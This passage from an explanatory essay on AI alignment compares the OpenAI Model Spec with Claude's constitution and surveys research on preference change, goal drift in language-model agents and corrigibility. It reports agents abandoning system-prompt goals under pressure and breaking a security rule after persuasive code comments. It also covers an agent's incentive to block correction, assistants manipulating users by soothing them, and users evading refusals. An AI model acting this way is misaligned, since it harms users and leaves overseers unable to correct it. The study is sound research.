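| The developer allowed them and the assistant posted them | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| The developer forbade them and the assistant refused | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |

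In the first row, "both" is the most accurate answer, since Ben misused the assistant and it failed to be what its developer intended. In the second row, "misuse" alone would leave out the developer's share of the blame. The third row shows a problem with per-user measures. The Codex test would count every refusal of a harmful request as misalignment with the user, so zero should not be the goal.

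### How alignment can make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They argue that misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, and that aligned AGI might let the people who control it do the same. People can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't follow their instructions, so deliberate misuse requires a system at least partly aligned with the user.

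They also distinguish two ways to be aligned with someone whose goals change. A system is *statically* aligned if its goals match the person's now, whatever happens later. It is *dynamically* aligned if its goals continue to match when the person's change, perhaps because its goal is to do whatever the person wants at the time. Suppose the review site deletes Ben's accusations and he decides to write to the restaurant's landlord instead. A statically aligned assistant would keep opening accounts, while a dynamically aligned one would start drafting letters. For ordinary errands, Ben and Alice would both want a dynamically aligned assistant, but it would also allow longer and more sophisticated misuse.

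Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment methods have the side effect of making models more useful to people with harmful aims, because they train models to be helpful and honest. Developers also train models to refuse, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. A model that had never learned to be helpful would arguably be less dangerous, even without refusal training.

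How serious this is depends partly on what access people have to the model. Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but only someone who can retrain it or reach its internal workings can change its aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still want developers to pursue alignment. They see the trade-off as a matter of degree and think reducing the risk of misuse will take better resistance to trickery, methods of controlling AI systems, and especially good governance.

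### The four-party account

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. Ben's reviews favour the user at society's expense. The assistant favours the developer at Alice's expense if it ranks restaurants by how much they pay its developer. It favours itself if its goal has drifted towards easy orders and it soothes Alice to get more of them. It can also favour society at the user's expense, for instance if a government has every assistant report what citizens eat.

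Under the account's standard for the user's side of the relationship, an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits them when they ask it to and in the way they expect. The paid ranking fails the last condition even if the restaurants are good, because Alice expects advice chosen for her. Soothing her also fails the standard, because she asked for help with her diet and got something else.

Because the account treats Ben's case as misalignment, it loses the useful distinction between a system that disobeys and one that obeys the wrong person. Always naming the parties restores it, as in "misaligned with the restaurant's owner in Ben's favour". The word "unduly" is a more serious difficulty, because almost everything an assistant does favours someone. If it wins Ben the last table at a popular restaurant, another customer loses it, and few people would object. To distinguish this from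 the fake reviews, a judge needs a view about what people owe each other, which the list of parties doesn't supply. Society has no single view either, since the owner, her competitors and the site's readers would all want different things from Ben's assistant.

### What developers let users change

In practice, developers decide which party takes priority when they conflict. OpenAI uses levels of authority, where a higher level overrides a lower one. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec set out five levels, and Mowshowitz found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged a year later.

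| Level | Where the instructions come from | What a user can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message to the model | Nothing |
| Developer | The business that builds an app on the model, and defaults in the Spec | Nothing |
| User | The user, and defaults in the Spec | Change the defaults by saying so |
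| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Change them by saying so or by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits it to swear, even if a guideline otherwise discourages swearing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives similar examples: a user can generally have the model mock them, despite a default against abuse, but can't get its help making a bomb. Text from other sources, such as a web page the model reads, has no authority by default, so an instruction hidden on a restaurant's website doesn't authorize Alice's agent to order the large menu.

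The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on preferences that the model only infers. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German IT site, these preferences may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level, and the model shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a related rule that users may ask for a one-sided answer, but the model may not give one merely because it thinks they would like it.

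The new version also covers what users might want on reflection. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to consider how a user might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they had overlooked or had time to think. The model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made, so the prediction can shape its advice but doesn't give it permission to act.

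OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it also added a root-level section in October 2025 that discourages behaviour likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Users can't switch this off, so on this point OpenAI puts its view of what is good for them above what they ask for.

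Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the corresponding document for Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that it plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The text published in January 2026 distinguishes three kinds of principal, or party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude usually trusts them in that order, but the order isn't strict, because users have some protections that operators can't remove. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them.

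Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term interests as well as what they want at the moment, without being paternalistic. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it should be suspicious of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing.

Alice's assistant would do badly on this last test, because it would have to tell her that it had been playing down her worries to make her easier to satisfy. The test is easier to apply than a baseline because it doesn't require estimating how she would have developed on her own. But it can only detect influence that the system has information about, so it would miss a recommender that changes people's tastes as a side effect.

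Both documents give a judge a standard written in advance, as Großmann recommends, but they are statements of intent, and both companies say their models don't fully meet them. The developer's target can also change. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the latest revision moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Under the written rules, an agent that ignored side effects because its user told it to would have broken the Spec in September and followed it in November, although the change may make little difference in practice. A judge who uses a developer's document as the standard therefore has to state which version.

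### One conflict under both documents

Suppose a delivery company builds an ordering assistant on one of these models. The company instructs the model to recommend only its partner restaurants, never to discuss health, and to tell hesitant customers that a dish is almost sold out, whether or not it is. Alice tells the assistant that she is trying to eat less fast food. She asks for something healthier and whether the burger is really running out.

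Under both documents, the company may recommend only its partners. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, partly because it expects overly restrictive apps to lose customers. Anthropic lets operators narrow Claude's job if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason.

The ban on discussing health is a harder case. Under OpenAI's ranking, a developer's instruction outranks Alice's request, so the model would not compare the meals' effects on her health unless a higher-level rule about safety applied. Claude could follow the same restriction, but it should tell Alice that it can't help with this here, so that she can ask elsewhere. With either model, she gets less help with her diet than an assistant of her own would give her.

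Neither model should tell her that the burger is running out if it isn't. In OpenAI's case, the chain of command alone would favour the company, so the refusal has to rest on something that ranks above the developer's instructions. It could rest on the promise about manipulation, although someone has to decide that a false sales pitch counts as manipulation, or on the root-level rules against breaking the law, since many countries prohibit such claims. In Anthropic's case, the refusal follows more directly from the protection against operators using Claude to deceive users to their disadvantage.

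If Alice orders the burger anyway, both models should place the order. OpenAI's model can mention what she said about her diet, unless the company has forbidden it, but can't decide for her. Anthropic's text leans towards autonomy when someone chooses a legal activity that endangers only themselves. The two agree partly because Alice hadn't earlier told the assistant to refuse her. If she had, the Spec's rule that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level would seem to support placing the order, but its instruction to respect the spirit of a request might support refusing.

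The ranking therefore determines which of Alice's wishes the company may override. A model that follows the ranking perfectly can be aligned with its developer's document and still fail Alice on health. Someone who reports only that "the model complied with the Spec" would miss that failure.

### Limits on personalisation

The per-user definition needs limits of this kind, and Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed three tiers of them in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023). National and international rules set the outermost limits. Within those, the organisation that provides the model sets its own restrictions and requirements, and users can adapt the model within both. The tiers are meant to keep the benefits of personalisation, such as models that suit people whose preferences are far from the average, while limiting risks such as polarisation, excessive reliance and loss of privacy.

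OpenAI's Spec has a rule with the same structure. In OpenAI's own consumer products, personalisation may never override any principle above the guideline level. Developers who build on its models may depart from this rule where it doesn't suit their products.

Ben's reviews would break the outer limits in many places, so under this scheme the assistant should refuse him regardless of his preferences. The scheme works less well for Alice. Soothing her involves no illegal content and might break no company rule, so it could pass as ordinary adaptation to a user who likes to hear comforting things. Limits on what a model may produce don't limit how far it may change someone through a long series of permitted answers. The scheme also assigns authority without showing that the people who hold it will use it well. If a government bans criticism of itself, the outermost limit would make every assistant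 in the country less useful to the people who most need an honest one. Only someone who already trusts the people setting the limits could accept Kirk and colleagues' proposal as an explanation of where personalisation should stop.

### Standards that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. An assistant, for example, should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. The goal is many systems that each follow the norms people have agreed for them, instead of one powerful system that pursues the combined preferences of humanity.

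This standard explains why the assistant refuses Ben's request, without any claim about what he really wants. A good human assistant would not post fake reviews for an employer, just as a good accountant would not hide a client's income. The standard includes loyalty to Ben, but within limits.

It also adds the system's role to the delivery example, which the rankings leave out. People expect a waiter to recommend the restaurant's own dishes, but a personal assistant who took a commission for the same recommendation would be dishonest unless the employer knew. So the same burger recommendation can be acceptable from the company's ordering assistant and misaligned from Alice's own agent, depending on which role she could reasonably think the system was playing. An agent that shops for her while earning money from the shops plays both roles at once.

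One objection is that human roles are a poor guide to AI roles. No human assistant has served millions of people at once, remembered everything each of them said, or known from thousands of similar cases which phrase would change an employer's mind. Where the comparison fails, somebody has to invent the standard, and at present that is mostly the developer. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. It has gathered public input for some revisions, but it doesn't need everyone's agreement.

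Requiring agreement also has drawbacks. The restaurant's owner has a stake in how Ben's agent behaves, but she is unlikely to be consulted before it acts. If stakeholders can't agree, the proposal needs a fallback, and whoever chooses it has much of the power that the stakeholders were meant to share by negotiating. Agreed roles can also be unjust, as when many people believed, for centuries, that a good servant never contradicted the master.

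*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers its arguments as a research agenda and doesn't claim they are decisive. Defenders can reply that people can criticise and renegotiate a bad role, as they have done with many human ones. This seems right, but it means that role standards change too. An assistant's duty of confidentiality, for example, might grow as people tell their agents more. One assistant still can't lower the standard for its own role by soothing one user, which is an advantage over using Alice's preferences as the target. But a company whose assistants talk to a large part of the population every day might shift what people expect of an assistant, and the people negotiating the standard would be among its users.

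## Telling whether the target moved or the system did

In January, Alice likes nearly every meal her assistant suggests. By June, she turns down most of its suggestions. Either she or the assistant may have changed.

If Alice's preferences changed, the developer should update the assistant to match them, but if the assistant changed, the developer should restore its January behaviour. Restoring the old behaviour when Alice has changed would hold her to preferences she no longer has, and updating the target to fit an assistant that drifted would make its fault the new standard.

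### Scoring old and new behaviour by old and new standards

A judge who kept records from January can score both versions of the assistant by both versions of Alice. With made-up scores out of ten, the results might be:

| What happened | January assistant, by January Alice | January assistant, by June Alice | June assistant, by January Alice | June assistant, by June Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
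| Alice changed | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| The assistant changed | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Both changed in the same way | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

June Alice gives the June assistant a 4 in both of the first two rows, so her dissatisfaction doesn't reveal the cause. The cause becomes clear only when she looks at the January suggestions again. In the last row she has no complaint, and the scores can't show whether the assistant followed her or led her.

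Most of these scores are easy to get. June Alice can reread old conversations, and the developer can send January's requests to the June assistant. But January Alice can't review anything the assistant does in June, so the judge needs a statement written in January of what she wanted.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this comparison to simulated users whose goals change during a conversation and who don't fully announce the change. When an agent fails, the paper's "staleness" measure checks whether the result would have met the user's earlier goal. If so, the agent was pursuing an outdated target. On shopping tasks, the agents compared succeeded 46% to 58% of the time and had staleness scores between 4% and 10%, so most failures had some other cause.

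Outside a simulation, nobody has a record of the user's true goal at each moment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no agreed criterion for goal drift. It contrasts an agent that acceptably changes its priorities in response to new intelligence with one that optimises for a mistaken reading of what people intended. Both would depart from the original plan.

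### Whether the person changed or only answered differently

Alice may also reject in June what she accepted in January without having changed, because people answer inconsistently. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often this happens with a serious moral question. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and which side of the screen each patient was on shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

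The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, which took up to two weeks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They changed their answers least often when nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

To look beyond single answers, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They then checked how often the models from different sessions agreed about new pairs of patients, after allowing for agreement by chance. Someone with settled principles who wavers over close calls would give unsteady answers but have similar models throughout. The participants divided like this:

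| | Similar models across sessions | Different models across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unsteady answers | 55 | 153 |

Because the researchers split people at the median of each measure, the table shows that the two kinds of instability tend to occur together, but not how many people changed their minds. The 153 people in the last cell greatly changed how much importance they gave to different features from session to session. They may have considered each case afresh, or answered partly at random.

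Comparing answers across shorter and longer gaps helps to separate these explanations. Purely random inconsistency should be equally common whether two answers are given an hour or a fortnight apart. In the study, agreement between a person's models did fall as the sessions got further apart, which suggests some real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A judge could make the same comparison with Alice. If she contradicts herself on 10% of repeated questions within one sitting, a rate of 12% after five months is little evidence that she changed, but if the rate is 40%, something has probably changed.

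Even a lasting change in someone's choices could come from fatigue or habit, so the assistant shouldn't necessarily follow it. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't show why an individual changed, and recommends also collecting people's reasons.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before and after. Of 470 such experiences, 17.5% came with a large shift, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The high threshold filters out small fluctuations, but the calculation doesn't subtract how often ratings would have moved that far without the experience, so 17.5% may overstate the effect.

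People also revise a rating because they have learned how the advice turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often changed their ratings of a chatbot's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance, after acting on them. If Alice gives a recipe five stars and then two after cooking it, she may have learned something about the recipe without her taste changing.

### Learning from old and new answers

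When preferences do change, a developer with years of feedback has to decide how much the old answers should count. Ordinary training counts them all equally. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead multiply the weight of each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present step, t is the step at which someone made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest comparison has a weight of 1 and one made 14 steps earlier has a weight of 0.49. They apply this to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first.

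Tests of the discounted method used existing data, relabelled so that preferences changed over time. In one test, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method predicted the final opinions correctly over 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. The gap reached 20 percentage points in tests where preferences flipped and the flip came late and affected most of the data. Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same.

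Learning a moving target still takes more data. Son and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences stay fixed. Halving the upper bound on the shortfall therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

Son and colleagues use Carroll and colleagues' terms to describe their approach as close to both privileged reward and initial reward. It privileges the preferences people have at the time of training, and later users get a finished model that reflects past preferences.

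Discounting older answers doesn't distinguish a change of mind from a temporary lapse. If Alice was exhausted when she gave her last twenty answers, those answers still count most. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests reweighting for legitimate changes and noise-resistant training for inconsistent answers, but a developer has to know which case applies.

Later methods are designed to adapt faster. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) keeps updating its scoring as new signals of satisfaction arrive, and acknowledges that constant changes can make scoring unstable, while fixed scoring can go out of date. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives the model examples of a person's choices so that it can infer their reward function without retraining. The inference is more reliable when the examples include how long the person took to choose.

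An assistant can have all the relevant evidence and still miss a change in what a user wants. Li and colleagues built simulated users who mention a life event but never say what they now prefer. One user enjoys Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. Each question offers five replies, and when a preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually fits the old preference. All 25 models in the main test chose that reply more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly. On average, it made up 29% of their wrong answers instead of 25%.

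Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 27% and 58% of a smaller set of questions correctly when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history. The intended answer is also a guess about a person, since many chief executives may still like Socratic discussion. A majority of human annotators picked the intended new preference for 87% of a sample of 60 questions.

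Asking the user is usually better than guessing. On retail customer-service tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that asked no questions succeeded 33% of the time after the user's goal had changed, while the best agent that could ask succeeded 62%.

### How far behind a learning assistant falls

An assistant that keeps learning about Alice will usually be somewhat out of date. Tomašev and colleagues represent the assistant's picture of a user's values as a point M, which follows the user's actual values V:

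M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here λ is the share of the remaining gap that the assistant closes at each step. Suppose that it has no influence on the user, whose values move in a straight line at speed v. Let g be the gap V − M. At each step the user's movement adds v to the gap and the assistant's learning removes λg, so

g(t + 1) = (1 − λ)g(t) + v

The gap stops growing when λg = v, which gives g = v/λ. If values move by 0.01 per step and λ is 0.1, the gap settles at 0.1. The assistant then stays ten steps behind, however long it runs.

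This kind of gap lies along the path the user's values have taken, and it shrinks by a tenth at each step once those values stop changing, so it doesn't indicate that the assistant's goal has drifted. If the goal had drifted, the gap would remain or keep growing after the user's values stopped changing.

A larger λ reduces the lag but makes the assistant more sensitive to noise. Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant see V exactly. If it instead sees V with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2, the same formula gives:

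| λ | Lag | Typical error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An assistant that relies only on Alice's latest answer does as badly here as one that hardly updates. The best λ depends on how fast she changes and how inconsistently she answers, so using the same λ for all users would work poorly for some of them.

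### Lock-in and trust traps

The calculation changes when the assistant also influences the user. Tomašev and colleagues assume that talking to the assistant pulls the user towards M with strength α. The user also learns from experience, moving at rate w towards E, the values best suited to current social conditions:

change in V per step = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

If E moves at a constant speed v, all three points eventually move at that speed. The assistant still has to close a gap of v/λ to keep up, so its distance from the user is the same as before. But M is now behind V, which means the assistant is pulling the user backwards with a force of αv/λ. To keep moving at speed v, the user needs w(E − V) to equal v + αv/λ. The user's distance from E is therefore

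v(α + λ) / (λw)

With v = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the distances are:

| Strength of the pull, α | Between user and assistant | Between user and E | Between assistant and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A developer who measured only how well the assistant matches its user would see 0.1 in every row and conclude that the pull does nothing, and so would the user. In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is exp(−γg²), where γ now stands for their sensitivity to a mismatch. With γ = 5 and g = 0.1, this is about 95% for every value of α. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a *trust trap*, in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, however far both have fallen behind E. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides part of the gap that would otherwise discourage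 the user.

They also simulated a sudden change in social conditions. Users under a weak pull (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those under a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Users recovered most slowly when the pull was strong (α above roughly 0.25) and learning was slow (λ below roughly 0.1).

The lag can spread from individuals to a whole society. Suppose that institutions follow the population's average values at rate κ, and that outside forces such as new technology would move social conditions at speed v₀. The speed at which conditions actually change is then

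v₀ / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

If κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, society moves at half of v₀ without any pull from assistants, a third of v₀ with α = 0.1, and a sixth with α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because assistants slow their users, who then slow their institutions. This is lock-in on a much larger scale than Bob's, and it can happen even if no assistant has a reason to manipulate anyone, because each one only reflects a slightly outdated picture of its user.

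How worrying this is depends on the assumptions. In the model, any pull makes people worse off on average under steady change, but only because the pull is always towards the past and E is defined as the best place to be. An assistant that helped Alice understand new circumstances would increase w instead. One that helped her become the person she was trying to be could put M ahead of V. If social conditions were getting worse, slower adaptation might be a benefit.

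Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the pull and speeding up learning when the user is far from E. Weakening the pull alone is not enough, because an outdated M drags the user back once the pull returns. Very fast learning could make the system swing back and forth. The larger difficulty is that the assistant would have to measure how far Alice's values are from those best suited to her society, and someone would have to decide which values those are.

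### Measuring drift in the system

Researchers can test whether a system moved by holding its goal fixed and watching what it does. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) set its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them toward the other goal without ever ordering them to change.

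They scored drift by comparison with a run that had no such pressure. Without pressure, an agent might put 80% of its available money into stocks that fit its goal. If it put in 60% under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This baseline serves the same purpose as the inaction baseline for people, but is much easier to obtain because a researcher can run the same agent twice.

All four of the 2024 models tested drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

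Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue another goal for a while and then return to their own. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. Agents generally drifted more through inaction than through action. An assistant like Alice's might similarly stop suggesting burgers but leave a weekly burger order in place, which a test of its new suggestions would miss.

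Conversation length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with gibberish, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

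Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across their experiments. An assistant could inherit drift like this if its developer upgraded the model but kept the old conversation history.

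Agents can also drift from their instructions towards values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to follow a rule while comments in the code argued against it. One rule for a payment service favoured speed over rechecking users' credentials. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was breaking the rule in every run. It hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Grok Code Fast 1 did drift the other way in a different test, exporting personal records without anonymising them.

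A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its instructions, so it measures misalignment only if those instructions are the right target. In Menon and colleagues' second environment, a simulated emergency room, the system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and critical patients may die while they wait. An agent that starts treating the sickest first gets a worse drift score. The hospital could call that agent misaligned, but most patients would not. However, an agent that abandons its instructions for good reasons is also easy to exploit. In the coding experiment, anyone able to edit the code could have invented a security concern to make the agent abandon its instructions.

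### Keeping a goal and accepting a new one

Making a system hold its goal more firmly would reduce drift, but could also make the goal harder to change when Alice's wishes change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the theory behind this. An agent that predicts the effects of rewriting itself and scores them by its present goal has a reason to keep that goal, like the agent that avoided its user so it could keep collecting rocks. An agent that ignores those effects may lose its goal by accident.

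Keeping its goal leads the assistant to protect Alice's interests while the goal is right, but the same reasoning works against her when she wants to change it. Suppose the assistant's present goal assigns a value of 10 to a future in which it carries on uncorrected and 2 to one in which she corrects it. By that goal, it gains 8 by preventing the correction, for instance by hiding the settings page.

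In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent that cooperates with correction despite this incentive. They wanted it to tolerate attempts to change it or shut it down, avoid deceiving or manipulating people, keep safety mechanisms working or report faults, and pass these properties on to any system it builds. One idea they examined was to compensate the agent for being corrected. If Alice's assistant received 8 extra points for a corrected future, both futures would be worth 10 and it would gain nothing by stopping her. But it would also have no reason to keep the settings page working, or to include one in another agent it created. None of the proposals in the paper met all the requirements.

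Current language models don't need to reason about self-preservation to show a similar problem. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt so that the goal became cutting emissions. Together with their test of resistance to pressure, the results for models from 2025 are:

| Model | Kept its goal under pressure | Adopted the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Yes | Yes |
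| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Yes | Mostly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | No |

All of these models would get a perfect score on a test for drift alone, although two of them kept pursuing a goal that their developer had withdrawn. They may not have noticed the change, since nobody announced it in the conversation. Tests of adaptation alone can also be misleading. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 customer-service tasks in which the user's goal changes partway through, and it measures recovery separately because an agent can complete many tasks and still be slow to adjust. But an agent that changed its goal whenever anyone suggested it would adapt very quickly and be useless to Alice. A developer needs to test whether the same system accepts changes from someone entitled to make them and resists pressure from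 someone who isn't.

Telling whether the target moved or the system did requires a rule about who may change the goal. Menon and colleagues give the system prompt priority over user messages. When they left the system prompt unchanged and added a user message asking for the opposite goal, the Gemini models followed the user, and they counted this as a failure. But if the user were Alice and the goal concerned her own diet, most people would want the assistant to follow her request.

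A good rule about authority still doesn't settle the case where the assistant has influenced the user's request. A corrigible assistant will drop the diet whenever Alice asks, even if she asks only because the assistant has spent months soothing her worries.

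## Testing whether a system shifts the preferences it is judged by

To test whether an assistant changes what people want, a developer can give it to a random half of a group of 2,000 people and check whether the two halves come to want different things. The test needs a group because nobody can observe what Alice would have wanted after the same months without the assistant.

### A test procedure

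Suppose the 2,000 people all want to eat better. Before anyone uses the assistant, they rate from 0 to 10 how much their health matters to them. They answer some questions twice, which shows how much their answers vary by chance. They also say which changes in themselves they would welcome. These answers give the judge a standard written in advance, but they can't show what causes any later change.

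The developer then randomly assigns a thousand people to get the assistant and a thousand to go without it, and everyone answers the same questions each week. If the average rating falls from 6.0 to 5.1 among people with the assistant and from 6.0 to 5.8 among those without it, the assistant probably lowered the rating by about 0.7. Anything else that happened in those weeks, including the repeated questioning, affected both groups. Random assignment matters because people whose resolve is already weakening may be the most eager to use an assistant that orders burgers.

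This comparison estimates the average effect but doesn't show whether the effect is bad, since a good nutrition course would also change people. The result also depends on what the second group gets, so choosing that means choosing the inaction baseline. Using a group with no assistant measures the whole effect of having one, while using a group with last year's version measures only the effect of the update and misses any influence the two versions share.

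Asking users about their preferences every week shows when a change began, and asking again some weeks after they stop using the assistant shows whether it lasted. The developer can then tell users how their preferences changed and ask whether they endorse the change. Regret is good evidence that something went wrong, but approval is weaker evidence that nothing did, because the assistant may have produced the approval too.

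Because the assistant was assigned at random, the answers of people who didn't get it are a fair estimate of what users would have said without its influence. Suppose 80% of users approve of caring less about their health, but only 15% of people without the assistant would want that change for themselves. Most of the approval then probably came from using the assistant. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, because people can misjudge a change they haven't experienced, just as those who have never learned to enjoy exercise may underrate it.

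Averages can hide severe effects on a few people. Suppose the assistant lowers the rating by 5 points in 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest, so the average falls by 0.1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of two groups of 1,000 typically differ by about 0.09 by chance, so the developer would not notice the drop. Comparing only the 20 susceptible people in each group would easily reveal the effect, since 5 points is about eight times the typical chance difference between groups of that size.

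It is better for the developer to name a few subgroups before testing, such as lonely people, ill people and unusually heavy users, because checking a hundred subgroups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms.

### Clicks and considered wants

The developer must also decide what counts as evidence of a preference. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that clicks, views and shares are poor evidence. She uses *functional misalignment* for cases where a system works as designed, but the behaviour it learns to predict does not match the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve.

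Lerman describes three causes. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system trained on behaviour mostly learns the reactions. The content it shows people then affects their behaviour, which becomes its next training data. Across millions of users, this loop can have unintended effects, such as hostility between political groups.

In the MusicLab experiment, people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and different songs became popular in otherwise identical groups. A song's quality, measured among people who saw no such ranking, was a poor guide to its popularity. Downloads on the ranked site therefore mostly measured the effects of the ranking rather than people's taste.

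Lerman recommends measuring behaviour separately from preferences and values, and asking people what they want on reflection. If Alice orders more burgers but still says, with time to think, that she wants to eat well, the assistant has probably made it easier for her to give in to temptation. If her considered answer changes too, the assistant may have changed what she wants. However, people may say what they think sounds good. Lerman also bases the argument on other people's findings, and acknowledges that researchers still dispute how far social media causes poor mental health.

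### Recommender simulations

Early tests used simulated users. Researchers can read a simulated user's preferences directly and run the same user again with a different system.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, placed users' tastes on a circle and started everyone near the same point. In some regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole session. Penalised versions of both also earned credit for suiting the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The average scores were:

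| Whose preferences score the recommendations | Immediate | Long-term | Immediate, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at that moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
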